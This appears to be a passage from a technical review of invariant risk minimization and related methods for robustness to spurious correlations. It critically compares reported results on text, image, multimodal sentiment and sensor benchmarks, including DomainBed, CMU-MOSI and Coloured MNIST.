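The penalty weight here was 1,000, ten times the weight in the main text experiments. Grunenwald and colleagues attribute the higher weight to the strong professional vocabulary and the more diffuse gender cue, but they report no search over other values. They also ran a six-profession task once, but give results only for ERM. ERM was 70.6% accurate even with the gender cue reversed, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed gender. The binary tasks, with their wrong labels and carefully chosen pairs, probably exaggerate how poorly ordinary training would perform across the full range of professions.

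### Actors' names in film reviews

Some planted cues already have a meaning outside the dataset. ActorCorr, another dataset in the study by Grunenwald and colleagues, replaces actors' names in film reviews, using Morgan Freeman for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones. A pretrained language model may already associate these names with different kinds of film. The replacements affected 5% of training reviews, and the name matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other.

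The test used each review in three versions: the original, one with the matching name and one with the misleading name. The reported OOD accuracy pools all three, which hides much of the effect, because a model that relies on the names has gains on the matching version that offset its losses on the misleading one. ERM scored 87.0% with matching names and 57.4% with misleading ones. IRM with a weight of 100 scored 72.6% and 67.1%. On the original reviews, which contain no planted name, IRM scored 71.6%, 4.3 points below ERM's 75.9%.

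The next table gives pooled accuracy, then the points lost when a misleading name replaces the original text. A negative loss means accuracy rose.

| Training | Pooled accuracy | Loss, negative reviews | Loss, positive reviews | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| IRM, weight 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| IRM, weight 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| IRM, weight 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
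| IRM, weight 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

At a weight of 10, IRM has the highest pooled accuracy, but its lead over ERM is only 0.6 points, about the size of the variation between runs. It also leaves most of the reliance on names in place.

A weight of 100 gives the smallest average drop in accuracy, but only because the effects of the two names partly cancel. Freeman's name still lowers accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points, while Sandler's name now raises accuracy on positive ones by 5.1. The model has started to associate Sandler's name with praise. The average absolute effect of a misleading name is 10.0 points at a weight of 100 and 6.3 at 75, so the lower weight is better on both accuracy and sensitivity. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model associates the two names with sentiment to different degrees, so one penalty weight suppresses them at different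 rates.

The best weight also depends on how common the cue is. When names appeared in 10% of training reviews, pooled accuracy was highest at a weight of 10. When they appeared in 25%, weights of 25 and 50 tied for the highest accuracy, at 72.8% compared with 71.7% for ERM. A weight of 50 also cut the average loss from 29.1 to 11.5 points. Someone who doesn't know which cue the model is using would have no obvious way to choose the weight.

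All these text experiments reverse the same cue whose link to the label varied across the training environments. They show that a model trained with IRM can learn to ignore that cue, but they don't test whether IRM also reduces errors from a second cue whose link to the label was constant in training.

### Comparisons with group-robust training on images

Experimenters who know the cue can use it in training. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) divides the training data into groups by label and cue, such as blond men and blond women, and minimises the loss on the worst group. This requires a record of the cue for every training example, whereas IRM requires only a record of which environment each example came from.

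Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on two standard image datasets. In CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue is gender. In Waterbirds, the task is to recognise the type of bird and the cue is the background, which the dataset's makers took from separate photographs. They also tested IRM and ERM on a version of Coloured MNIST. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

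| Dataset | Environment diversity, as labelled | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Low | 54% | 61% | not tested |
| Coloured MNIST | High | 76% | 84% | not tested |
| CelebA | Low | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA | High | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | Low | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds | High | 84% | 86% | 87% |

Group DRO did best throughout on CelebA and Waterbirds, though its one-point leads over IRM in the high-diversity rows are too small to mean much. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods, including these three, on 12 datasets and found that existing methods make models more robust across subgroups only for certain types of shift.

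Group DRO can do considerably better than its low-diversity scores in the table. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists its worst-group accuracy as 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA in the standard evaluation, where it has group labels for both training and validation. IRM is therefore hard to recommend over Group DRO when the spurious cue has been recorded, and the case for using it is limited to cues that nobody has recorded.

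On CelebA and Waterbirds, Zhou and colleagues moved from "low" to "high" diversity by cutting the bias shared by the environments from 0.9 to 0. This removes most of the benefit of using the cue, so ERM improves too, by 13 points on CelebA and 16 on Waterbirds. IRM's lead over ERM shrinks from 6 points to 1 on CelebA and from 6 to 2 on Waterbirds, so these results do not show that diversity makes the penalty more effective.

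A similar problem affects their Coloured MNIST results. High diversity there means that the rate at which colour disagrees with the label differs by 0.8 between environments. With two environments of equal size, the average rate must then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data and ERM gains little from using it, even without a penalty.

This version of Coloured MNIST is also easier than the original. A greyscale model reached 93.0% with 2,000 training images, which would be impossible if a quarter of the test labels were wrong. With a medium difference of 0.4 between environments, IRM scored 91.0%, ERM 90.0%, and a model trained to suppress colour 91.5%. With only 500 images, the greyscale model scored 82.0%, the colour-suppressing model 74.5%, IRM 72.0% and ERM 69.0%. IRM's advantage over ERM was small in both cases, and suppressing the known cue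 helped more.

The strangest result is that IRM's worst-group accuracy was 7 points higher than ERM's when diversity was zero. Its lead at the highest diversity was only 8 points. At zero diversity, colour has the same link to the label in both environments, so the best rule for the pooled data is also the best rule for each environment. The IRMv1 penalty on that rule is zero, so IRM should learn the same rule as ERM. According to Zhou and colleagues' own theory, such environments contain no information about which feature is the cue.

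Zhou and colleagues do not explain this. Chance differences between small samples, different training settings or a general curb on overconfident predictions could each produce such a gap. Whatever the reason, most of IRM's lead on this test appears even when the environments contain nothing for the penalty to detect. Comparing IRM with the same penalty applied to randomly shuffled environments would give a fairer estimate of what invariance contributes.

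## Results on multimodal sentiment data with a shifted test set

The experimenters in the last section could vary the planted cues at will. The nearest equivalent for video is a new split of CMU-MOSI, in which the test clips link words to sentiment differently from the training clips. CmIR, which penalises differences between noisy copies of each clip's features, does well on this test, but there is much less evidence that the penalty is the reason.

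### Building the shifted test set

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, start from the observation that sentiment models depend heavily on words, including words that express no sentiment. In CMU-MOSEI, the larger collection, "movie" appears more often in negative training clips than in positive ones, so a model can learn to treat the word itself as a complaint. To test for this, they divided each collection again using simulated annealing, a search method that makes many small random changes:

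1. Split the collection at random into a main part and an OOD part.
2. For every word, compare how its samples are spread over the sentiment categories in the two parts.
3. Swap some samples between the parts. Keep the swap if it brings the overall difference closer to a target chosen in advance. Otherwise, keep it only with some probability, which stops the search from getting stuck early.

For CMU-MOSI, the search put 12 of the 93 videos in the OOD test set. Of the rest, 59 went to training, 10 to validation and 12 to an in-distribution test set. Sun and colleagues don't give the number of clips, but the seven-level accuracies they report for their own method (40.75%, 42.25% and 41.75%) are all multiples of 0.25, which is consistent with 400 clips. The binary scores, which leave out neutral clips, fit a total of about 385. At that size, one clip changes accuracy by about a quarter of a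 point. Since each video is a monologue, the OOD test set has at most twelve speakers.

The shift makes the words less reliable. On the CMU-MOSEI version, a text-only model fell from 80.3% in-distribution to 65.5% on the OOD set. MAG-BERT, which also uses sound and video, fell from 82.8% to 74.6%.

But the search changes only the link between words and sentiment. The clips still come from the same website, in the same language, with labels from the same project. The search does not make smiles accompany praise less often, so the test does not measure the kind of error Mai and Han use to motivate CmIR.

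The search also treats all words alike, so it can select clips in which "great" goes with a complaint as readily as clips in which "movie" goes with praise. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from sarcasm, negation and other difficult language, which would cause errors even in a model that used no spurious cues.

### CLUE, GEAR and tests for the other modalities

The same 2022 paper introduced CLUE, which tries to remove the misleading influence of words. It trains a text-only model alongside a multimodal one and combines their predictions. At test time, it estimates what the combined model would predict from the text alone and subtracts a multiple of this from the full prediction. With Self-MM as the multimodal model, CLUE raised binary accuracy on the OOD set from 78.1% to 79.9%. CLUE uses the subtraction only on the OOD test, so a user would have to know in advance whether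 the data will be in-distribution or OOD.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding*, object that counterfactual methods such as CLUE and MulDeF target narrowly defined biases. That narrow focus should help CLUE on this test, because the bias it targets is the one that shifts.

*General Debiasing for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Sun, Ni and colleagues, 2023) presents GEAR, a method that works without anyone identifying the biased modality. It gives each modality two feature extractors and trains one of them to exploit whatever is easiest to learn. If these easy features predict a clip's label well, the clip gets a low weight in the main training. A positive clip containing "movie" would then get more weight than a negative clip containing the same word. The method assumes that spurious cues are easier to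 learn than content features, which is often but not always true.

The GEAR paper also tests sound and video separately. Sun and colleagues grouped each modality's features into 100 clusters, then discarded test clips until each cluster had the same number from each sentiment category. They balanced words in a similar way. The table gives binary accuracy on CMU-MOSI.

| Test set | Self-MM | GEAR |
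|---|---|---|
| Usual | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Words balanced | 81.2% | 82.1% |
| Sound balanced | 83.7% | 84.3% |
| Video balanced | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| All three balanced | 80.5% | 82.1% |

Self-MM loses only one point when the video features are balanced, compared with 3.6 when the words are. Either these models make little use of faces, or the clusters are too crude to isolate the facial cues the models use. The balancing also has the same weakness as the word search, since a cluster of smiling faces would have to contain as many complaints as compliments. In this paper, smiles count as robust features and a blue background as a biased one, whereas Mai and Han treat the smile as the spurious cue in their example.

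These would be natural tests for CmIR, but Mai and Han report no results on them. Some visual cues could not mislead CmIR on CMU-MOSI, because its visual input consists of 47 facial measurements, such as muscle movements and landmark positions. For example, it has no direct access to background colour.

### CmIR's scores

CmIR was already ahead on ordinary test sets. Mai and Han report binary accuracy of 89.6% on CMU-MOSI, against 88.5% for the best rivals, and 87.8% on CMU-MOSEI, against 87.4%. On CH-SIMS v2, a Chinese collection, CmIR scored 81.9% against 80.6%, and on the sarcasm clips of MUStARD it scored 80.0% against 77.9%.

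The next table shows results on the shifted version of CMU-MOSI. ITHP, which has no causal component, treats one modality as primary, uses the others to refine it and compresses away what seems redundant. MulDeF adjusts for biases in text, audio and video during training and subtracts them at test time.

| Method | Binary, usual test | Binary, OOD | Fall | Seven levels, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
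| CmIR | 89.6% | 84.4% | 5.2 | 48.5% |
| ITHP | 88.5% | 81.3% | 7.2 | 41.3% |
| Self-MM | 84.9% | 78.1% | 6.8 | 40.3% |
| CLUE | – | 79.9% | – | 41.8% |
| MulDeF | – | 81.5% | – | 42.9% |
| GEAR | – | 82.1% | – | – |

CmIR's lead over ITHP in binary accuracy grows from 1.1 points on the usual test to 3.1 on the shifted one, though Mai and Han give 1.5 and 3.5 in their text. The 3.5-point figure matches a different measure, which counts neutral clips as non-negative and on which CmIR scored 83.0% and ITHP 79.5%. In seven-level accuracy, CmIR's lead grows more, from 2.1 points to 7.2, because its accuracy is only 1.3 points lower on the shifted test, compared with 6.4 for ITHP.

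Each fall is the difference in score between two separately trained models. Mai and Han chose one noisy copy per clip and an invariance weight of 0.1 for the usual version of CMU-MOSI, but four copies and a weight of 0.01 for the shifted version. The training videos also differ. The two-point difference between CmIR's fall and ITHP's therefore reflects the tuning and the new split as well as the shifted words.

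CmIR's 2.3-point lead over GEAR is not a like-for-like comparison either. GEAR's 82.1% matches the score in its own paper on the word-balanced set, which appears to be an easier test, because Self-MM gets 81.2% there and 78.1% on the set from the CLUE paper. A fairer comparison is each method's lead over Self-MM on the same clips, which is 0.9 points for GEAR and 6.3 for CmIR. But CmIR already led Self-MM by 4.7 points on the usual test, so most of its 6.3-point lead is not due to the shift.

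With about 385 clips, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and more if predictions for the same speaker tend to be right or wrong together. CmIR's lead over ITHP is about twelve clips. Mai and Han ran both methods with ten random seeds on the usual CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI test sets and found that CmIR's advantage in accuracy was statistically significant. They report no significance test for the OOD set.

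### Noise that was absent from training

Mai and Han also tested CmIR on corrupted features. They replaced each feature vector X with

(1 − r)X + r·noise,

where r ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. The training data contained Gaussian noise. Each test clip had an even chance of receiving either Laplace noise, which has more extreme values, or random erasure of some features. The three rival methods are all designed to cope with noisy modalities. Mean error is the average absolute error on the scale from −3 to 3, and the table averages over the seven noise levels.

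| Method | CMU-MOSI, binary | CMU-MOSI, mean error | CMU-MOSEI, binary | CMU-MOSEI, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CmIR | 86.7% | 0.685 | 86.4% | 0.568 |
| Multimodal Boosting | 86.2% | 0.976 | 84.9% | 0.741 |
| C-MIB | 85.8% | 1.624 | 83.5% | 0.940 |
| TMDC | 85.1% | 0.837 | 84.4% | 0.723 |

Binary accuracy differs little between the methods on CMU-MOSI. CmIR is half a point ahead of Multimodal Boosting on average, but behind it at two of the seven noise levels. The mean errors differ far more, and C-MIB's is more than twice CmIR's.

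At r = 0.7 on CMU-MOSI, C-MIB has a mean error of 3.5 but still gets 84.0% of the signs right. A model that always predicts 0 is never off by more than 3, so C-MIB must be predicting values far outside the scale. CmIR keeps its predictions within a sensible range, which is useful, but a penalty on sensitivity to noise should encourage this whether or not the model has stopped using spurious cues.

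The unfamiliar noise was also a small shift. CmIR averaged 87.0% on CMU-MOSI when the test noise was Gaussian, as in training, only 0.3 points higher than with the unfamiliar noise. C-MIB and Multimodal Boosting scored 1.1 and 0.9 points higher with the unfamiliar noise than with Gaussian noise.

### What the penalty contributed

Mai and Han removed CmIR's parts one at a time, but only for the usual CMU-MOSI test.

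| Version | Binary | Seven levels |
|---|---|---|
| Full CmIR | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| Without the invariance penalty | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| Without the orthogonality term | 86.9% | 45.7% |
| Without the reconstruction term | 88.1% | 47.7% |
| Raw features, none of the three | 85.8% | 46.3% |

The invariance penalty adds 2.9 points here, which suggests that it acts as ordinary regularisation. That is plausible with such a large model and so few clips. Removing spurious cues should lower accuracy on an in-distribution test, where those cues still predict the label, and IRM lowered in-distribution accuracy every time in Grunenwald and colleagues' main text experiments. The orthogonality term, which doesn't compare environments, adds almost as much as the invariance penalty.

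For the OOD set, Mai and Han instead varied the settings. Performance dropped most when they lowered the weight of the invariance penalty, but binary accuracy stayed at 81% or above in all their tests of the three weights and the number of environments. They also varied the noise strength. The table lists the strength for the weakest noisy copy, and the other three copies get two, three and four times as much noise.

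| Noise strength | Binary, OOD | Seven levels, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 79.7% | 43.5% |
| 0.0000001 | 82.8% | 45.8% |
| 0.000001 | 84.1% | 47.5% |
| 0.00001 | 83.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.0001 | 84.0% | 47.3% |
| 0.001 | 84.4% | 48.0% |
| 0.01 | 83.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.1 (default) | 84.4% | 48.5% |
| 1 | 84.6% | 49.0% |

With noise of one millionth, CmIR scores 84.1%, which is about one fewer correctly classified clip than with the default noise, which is 100,000 times stronger. Mai and Han conclude that very weak noise cannot simulate diverse environments and that CmIR is robust over the rest of the range, but CmIR works over far too wide a range for this explanation.

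Suppose one feature measured how broadly a speaker smiles, from 0 to 1. Noise with a strength of one millionth would typically change a score of 0.8 to 0.800001, or to 0.800004 in the noisiest copy. Even a model that relied entirely on the smile would therefore produce almost identical representations for every noisy copy. By contrast, a different microphone or a badly lit room would change many features at once, by a noticeable part of their normal range.

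Such weak noise should hardly affect training either. For small disturbances, the distance between two representations is proportional to the noise strength. Cutting the noise from 0.1 to one millionth therefore shrinks the penalty by a factor of 100,000, as if Mai and Han had kept the default noise and lowered the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.0000001. If CmIR scores 84.1% with a penalty that small, its lead over ITHP on this test probably comes from something else, such as the other loss terms, the network or the tuning.

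The low score at the weakest setting remains unexplained. Computers commonly store such features as 32-bit numbers, which near 1 are about 0.0000001 apart, so the weakest noise would often round away and leave the copies identical. But by the calculation above, the penalty should already have been negligible at strengths that still gave 84%, so losing it should not have lowered the score. Chance differences between training runs could also be the cause, though the steady rise in both measures over the first three settings is some evidence against this. If chance is the cause, the main result is weaker too, because the 3.1-point difference between the weakest setting and the next equals CmIR's lead over ITHP.

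Training CmIR on the 59 videos with the invariance weight set to zero, over several random seeds, would show how much the penalty contributes. Shuffling features between clips would be a better simulation than adding noise, because it can change which cues accompany which labels. GEAR and the method of Jiang and colleagues both do this by splitting each representation into a robust part and a shortcut part, swapping in the shortcut part of another clip, and training the model to predict the original label. Their weakness is that the model has to learn the split from pooled data. In GEAR, the shuffling added 0.6 points on the CMU-MOSI test set with all three modalities balanced.

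### FaShift: suppress, preserve or attenuate

Hu and colleagues designed FaShift to avoid suppressing everything that varies between environments. It splits the representation into six factors of 32 numbers each and selects a treatment for each factor separately. On CMU-MOSI, each speaker counts as an environment.

To measure a factor's effect, Hu and colleagues take a clip by one speaker and find the eight clips by another speaker that are most similar in the other five factors. They replace the factor with its average over those eight clips and record how much the model's prediction changes. Repeating this over pairs of speakers gives an average effect Δ and an instability V, which is the standard deviation of the effect divided by its mean. The rule is then:

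- If Δ is at most 0.2, the factor hardly matters to the prediction, and FaShift suppresses it by giving it a weight of 0.
- If Δ is above 0.2 and V is at most 0.6, FaShift preserves the factor with a weight of 1.
- If both are above their thresholds, FaShift attenuates the factor. Its weight is roughly Δ/(Δ + λS), after rescaling, where S combines V with the instability of the factor's interactions with others. With Δ = 0.6 and λS = 0.3, the weight is 0.67.

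The rule measures how steadily the model uses a factor, not how reliably the factor predicts the label, because it compares two of the model's predictions without using the true labels. Suppose a model gives smiles the same large weight for everyone, although smiles mean praise from some speakers and sarcasm from others. Replacing the smile could then change the prediction by a similar amount for every pair of speakers, and FaShift would keep the cue. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their replacements do not establish causal effects.

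Their ablation covers CMU-MOSEI and CH-SIMS but not CMU-MOSI. On the OOD version of CMU-MOSEI, accuracy was 74.1% with every factor weighted 1 and 78.5% with the three-way rule. The rule helped about as much without a shift, raising in-distribution accuracy from 84.6% to 88.2%. On CH-SIMS it added 7.4 points in-distribution but only 3.4 on the OOD set, whereas a method that specifically corrected for shifts should help most where there is one. The gains are also surprisingly large for reweighting six factors in an otherwise frozen network.

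On the shifted CMU-MOSI test, FaShift scored 81.2%, ahead of 79.7% for the best rival with an OOD entry in Hu and colleagues' table. The table has no OOD entry for CmIR or ITHP, and its caption attributes such gaps to unavailable results and code. But Mai and Han report OOD results for both methods and link to CmIR's code. Self-MM scores 76.7% in both papers, so Hu and colleagues appear to use the measure that counts neutral clips as non-negative. On that measure, CmIR scores 83.0%, 1.8 points higher than FaShift, even though FaShift starts from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, an encoder with about twenty times as many parameters as all of CmIR. On the usual test, FaShift scores higher, with 90.9% to CmIR's 89.6%.

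## Results on naturally occurring shifts

Naturally occurring shifts, such as a hospital buying a new scanner or a wildlife camera being moved to another valley, aren't designed to suit the penalty. On test sets that reflect such shifts, well-tuned ERM has generally done about as well as IRM. Defenders of invariance penalties reply that most of these test sets contain no spurious cue worth removing.

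### DomainBed

In 2020, papers on this problem used different datasets, networks and tuning methods, so their scores were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, reran nine training methods under equal conditions. Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into environments. Two are versions of MNIST with coloured or rotated digits. The other five use images that nobody altered for the test:

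- PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- VLCS combines photographs from four older collections.
- Office-Home shows everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs.
- Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from cameras at different locations.
- DomainNet shows objects in six visual styles.

Each environment served in turn as the test set while the others supplied the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each method and test environment, then repeated the study twice with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives OOD accuracy for settings chosen using only data from the training environments.

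| Dataset | ERM | IRM | CORAL | MMD | Domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 84.6% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 67.7% | 65.4% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.9% | 46.4% | 49.3% | 48.4% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 35.7% | 41.8% | 39.4% | 38.4% |
| Average of the five | 63.8% | 62.5% | 64.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |

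On average over five datasets, CORAL is 0.3 points ahead of ERM and IRM is 1.3 points behind. Nearly all of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet. On the other four datasets, IRM is ahead of ERM on two and behind on two, and their averages differ by 0.2 points. Over all seven datasets, no method beat ERM's average by more than a point, however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings.

Their ERM also beat the best published results they found on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They credit a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, and accept that the same changes might improve some rival methods. Some of the gains in earlier papers may therefore reflect a weak ERM baseline.

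On the five natural datasets, every method trained on images with random crops, flips and colour changes, and with some images converted to greyscale. The colour changes and greyscale discourage a network from relying on exact colours, so the ERM baseline already had some of what a simulated environment is meant to provide.

The first release of DomainBed did not include V-REx. *Vision Based Machine Learning Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2023) ranks V-REx first among the methods it compared on PACS, but a lead on one dataset is weak evidence because the ranking of methods changes often in the table above.

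### Choosing the penalty weight without test data

Someone who deploys a model usually has no labelled data from the conditions where it will be used, so they have to choose λ without it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules for choosing λ.

Training-environment validation holds back part of each training environment and picks the settings that score best on the held-back data. Spurious cues still help prediction on that data, so a penalty that removes them lowers the score, and the rule tends to select a λ too small to matter. In the main-text experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM scored below ERM on familiar data all nine times, so this rule would have selected ERM over IRM every time.

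Leave-one-out validation trains on all but one of the training environments, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each. This imitates a new environment more closely, but only if the spurious cue fails in the environment left out. With two training environments, it leaves just one for training, so the penalty has no second environment to compare it with.

Test-environment validation picks the settings that score best on data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, but they report it for reference. They limited each method to 20 choices of settings and did not allow early stopping.

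| How they chose the settings | Coloured MNIST, ERM | Coloured MNIST, IRM | Five natural datasets, ERM | Five natural datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 63.8% | 62.5% |
| Leave one out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 62.9% | 61.2% |
| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

The Coloured MNIST scores are averages over three test environments, in which colour disagrees with the label 10%, 20% and 90% of the time. Only the 90% environment is a hard test. When either of the others is the test set, the 90% environment is in the training data, so colour is nearly useless in the pooled data and ERM learns shape. A model that used shape in those two cases and colour in the hard one would score 75%, 75% and 10%, an average of 53%. Both methods score about this when their settings are chosen using data from the training environments.

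IRM's large lead on Coloured MNIST therefore depends on having test data. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't explain IRM's results on the five natural datasets, where it was 2.1 points behind ERM even with settings chosen on the test environment.

The choice of settings often matters more than the choice of method. On Terra Incognita, choosing settings with access to test data raised ERM's accuracy by 5.5 points, while the nine methods were within 3.2 points of each other without it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. This is a fair requirement for an invariance penalty, since λ determines whether the model keeps the spurious cue.

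A small validation set in which the cue fails may not be enough either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examined methods for reducing a model's reliance on known cues. In all but one of its datasets, each minority group, whose examples contradict the cue, had only two examples. Validation scores for the corrected models were much too high, and on the harder datasets they sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. Two examples are easy to get right by chance. A model that guesses between two classes gets both right a quarter of the time, so at least one of 20 independent guessers almost certainly will.

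DomainBed's protocol may also leak information about the test environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the usual definition of the task ignores pretrained weights. When photographs form the test environment in PACS, for example, a network pretrained on a million photographs has already learned from images of that kind. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between methods, because every method started from the same weights.

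### Natural groupings of text

DomainBed contains only images. WILDS, a collection that Koh and colleagues published in 2021, also includes text, and its shifts come from real applications, such as tissue slides from different hospitals. Grunenwald and colleagues summarise the WILDS results as showing that IRM has no consistent advantage over standard training.

A 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. IRM brought little benefit when the environments were the genres in the dataset. It did better when the researchers constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

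Genres can differ in many ways without differing in how well a cue predicts the label. For example, models for this task often treat a negation word such as "not" as a sign of contradiction. If negation predicts contradiction as strongly in fiction as in travel guides, the penalty will not discourage a model from relying on it. The researchers who built environments around a bias avoided this problem, but they had to know the bias in advance.

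In 2022, Peyrard and colleagues trained language models with an invariance objective and also found clearer benefits in controlled tests of bias removal than on varied collections of text.

### Recent comparisons

Yoshida and Slavakis tested IRMv1 and several variants with a ResNet-18 on two datasets with artificially added colours and two natural datasets. FashionMNIST replaces MNIST's digits with pictures of clothing.

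| Method | Coloured MNIST | Coloured FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| IRMv1 with their variance penalty | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 56.7% |

Averaged over all four datasets, IRMv1 leads ERM 68.2% to 48.4%. On the two natural datasets alone, ERM leads 67.2% to 67.0%. The overall average therefore overstates how much IRMv1 would help with ordinary photographs.

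Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, follows the same pattern. IRMv1 cut the average mismatch from 57.9 to 10.4 points on Coloured MNIST, but raised it from 12.8 to 14.7 on PACS and from 22.1 to 22.8 on VLCS.

In 2026, Dong and colleagues updated the comparison for models that combine several modalities. They trained 7,402 networks and chose all settings with data from the training environments. One of their methods, JAT, uses domain-adversarial training on each modality and on the combined representation, so it is an invariance penalty that matches feature distributions. The table compares JAT with ERM, the best of the eight specialised methods on each task, and a model trained on the target environment.

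| Task | ERM | JAT | Best specialised method | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking actions in a new kitchen | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals or cartoons | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in a new collection of clips | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

JAT beats ERM on all four tasks, but by a point or less on three of them. Dong and colleagues describe the gains from specialised methods as marginal, which fits the sentiment results but understates the 8.3-point gain on motor faults. That gain came from MOOSA, which trains the network on extra tasks, such as reconstructing one modality from another, so it is not evidence for penalising differences between environments. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the test results also makes the gains look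 larger than a user could expect.

The last column shows plenty of room for improvement, but an invariance penalty cannot achieve all of it. Removing cues from a model trained on real people and animals cannot teach it what cartoon animals look like, as training on cartoons would.

### A sweep of the penalty weight on sensor data

Most benchmark papers report one score per method, so they don't show how the result depends on the penalty weight λ. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* varied λ on two industrial sensor datasets, penalizing the variance of the losses as in V-REx. C-MAPSS contains simulated aircraft engine data, and the task is to predict how long an engine will last. MetroPT-3 contains real readings from a metro train's compressor. A clustering algorithm divided each dataset into three environments. The table gives the root-mean-square error from a single training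 run at each weight.

| Penalty weight | C-MAPSS | MetroPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111.48 | 0.583 |
| 0.1 | 110.27 | 0.509 |
| 0.5 | 108.82 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 107.60 | 0.578 |
| 2 | 108.99 | 0.476 |
| 10 | 108.85 | 0.543 |

On C-MAPSS, every penalty weight from 0.5 to 10 works about equally well. The paper interprets the results as a clean U-shape with its minimum at λ = 1, but the single run behind that minimum was lucky. Five further runs at the same weight had a mean error of 108.74, with a standard deviation of 0.96. A moderate penalty seems to help a little, since this mean is 2.5% below the error at λ = 0, which comes from only one run.

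On MetroPT-3, the error rises from 0.486 to 0.578 and then falls to 0.476 as λ goes from 0.5 to 1 to 2. The penalty could not plausibly cause this pattern, so training noise must account for much of these differences. The paper warns against ranking the values of λ in this range.

The C-MAPSS errors in the sweep are around 108, while those in the paper's main results are around 45. The paper does not explain the difference, so it is unclear whether both sets of results come from the same system.

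The paper also assumes that only the distribution of inputs changes between training and test, while the link between the full set of inputs and the label stays the same. No combination of readings would then become misleading in the new conditions, so if the penalty helps, it may do so by limiting overfitting.

A third dataset would have suited the sweep better. It contains 36 months of readings from chemical sensors that drift as they age. The readings are divided into ten batches, the first five for training and the rest for testing. The paper's complete method raised accuracy there from 64.8% to 69.1%, but that method also generates synthetic data and reweights examples, so the gain cannot be credited to the penalty.

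### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful cues

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer the main defence of invariance methods in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that many popular benchmarks cannot show the benefit of removing spurious cues, because the cues in them never become harmful.

In Coloured MNIST, for example, if colour agreed with the label in 80% of test images, down from 85% in training, the distribution would have shifted, but the colour rule would still beat the shape rule by five points. The colour rule would lose only if agreement fell below 75%. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives the general condition: the link between the cue and the label must reverse or become sufficiently weak outside the training distribution.

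On many benchmarks, models' OOD accuracy rises almost linearly with their in-distribution accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. This suggests that the test set does not penalize spurious cues, since models that exploit more cues do better in-distribution and should do worse on a test set where those cues are harmful. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that the strong positive correlation disappears when a benchmark meets their conditions. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that many of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets they checked showed accuracy on the line.

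Some naturally occurring cues are harmful. Stanford HAI gives the example of chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, many of which show a tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well on these images but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

The argument fits the results above. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that, in every DomainBed dataset except Coloured MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the link between image and label. For example, a sketch of a horse is still labelled "horse". IRM and ERM score about the same on this kind of shift.

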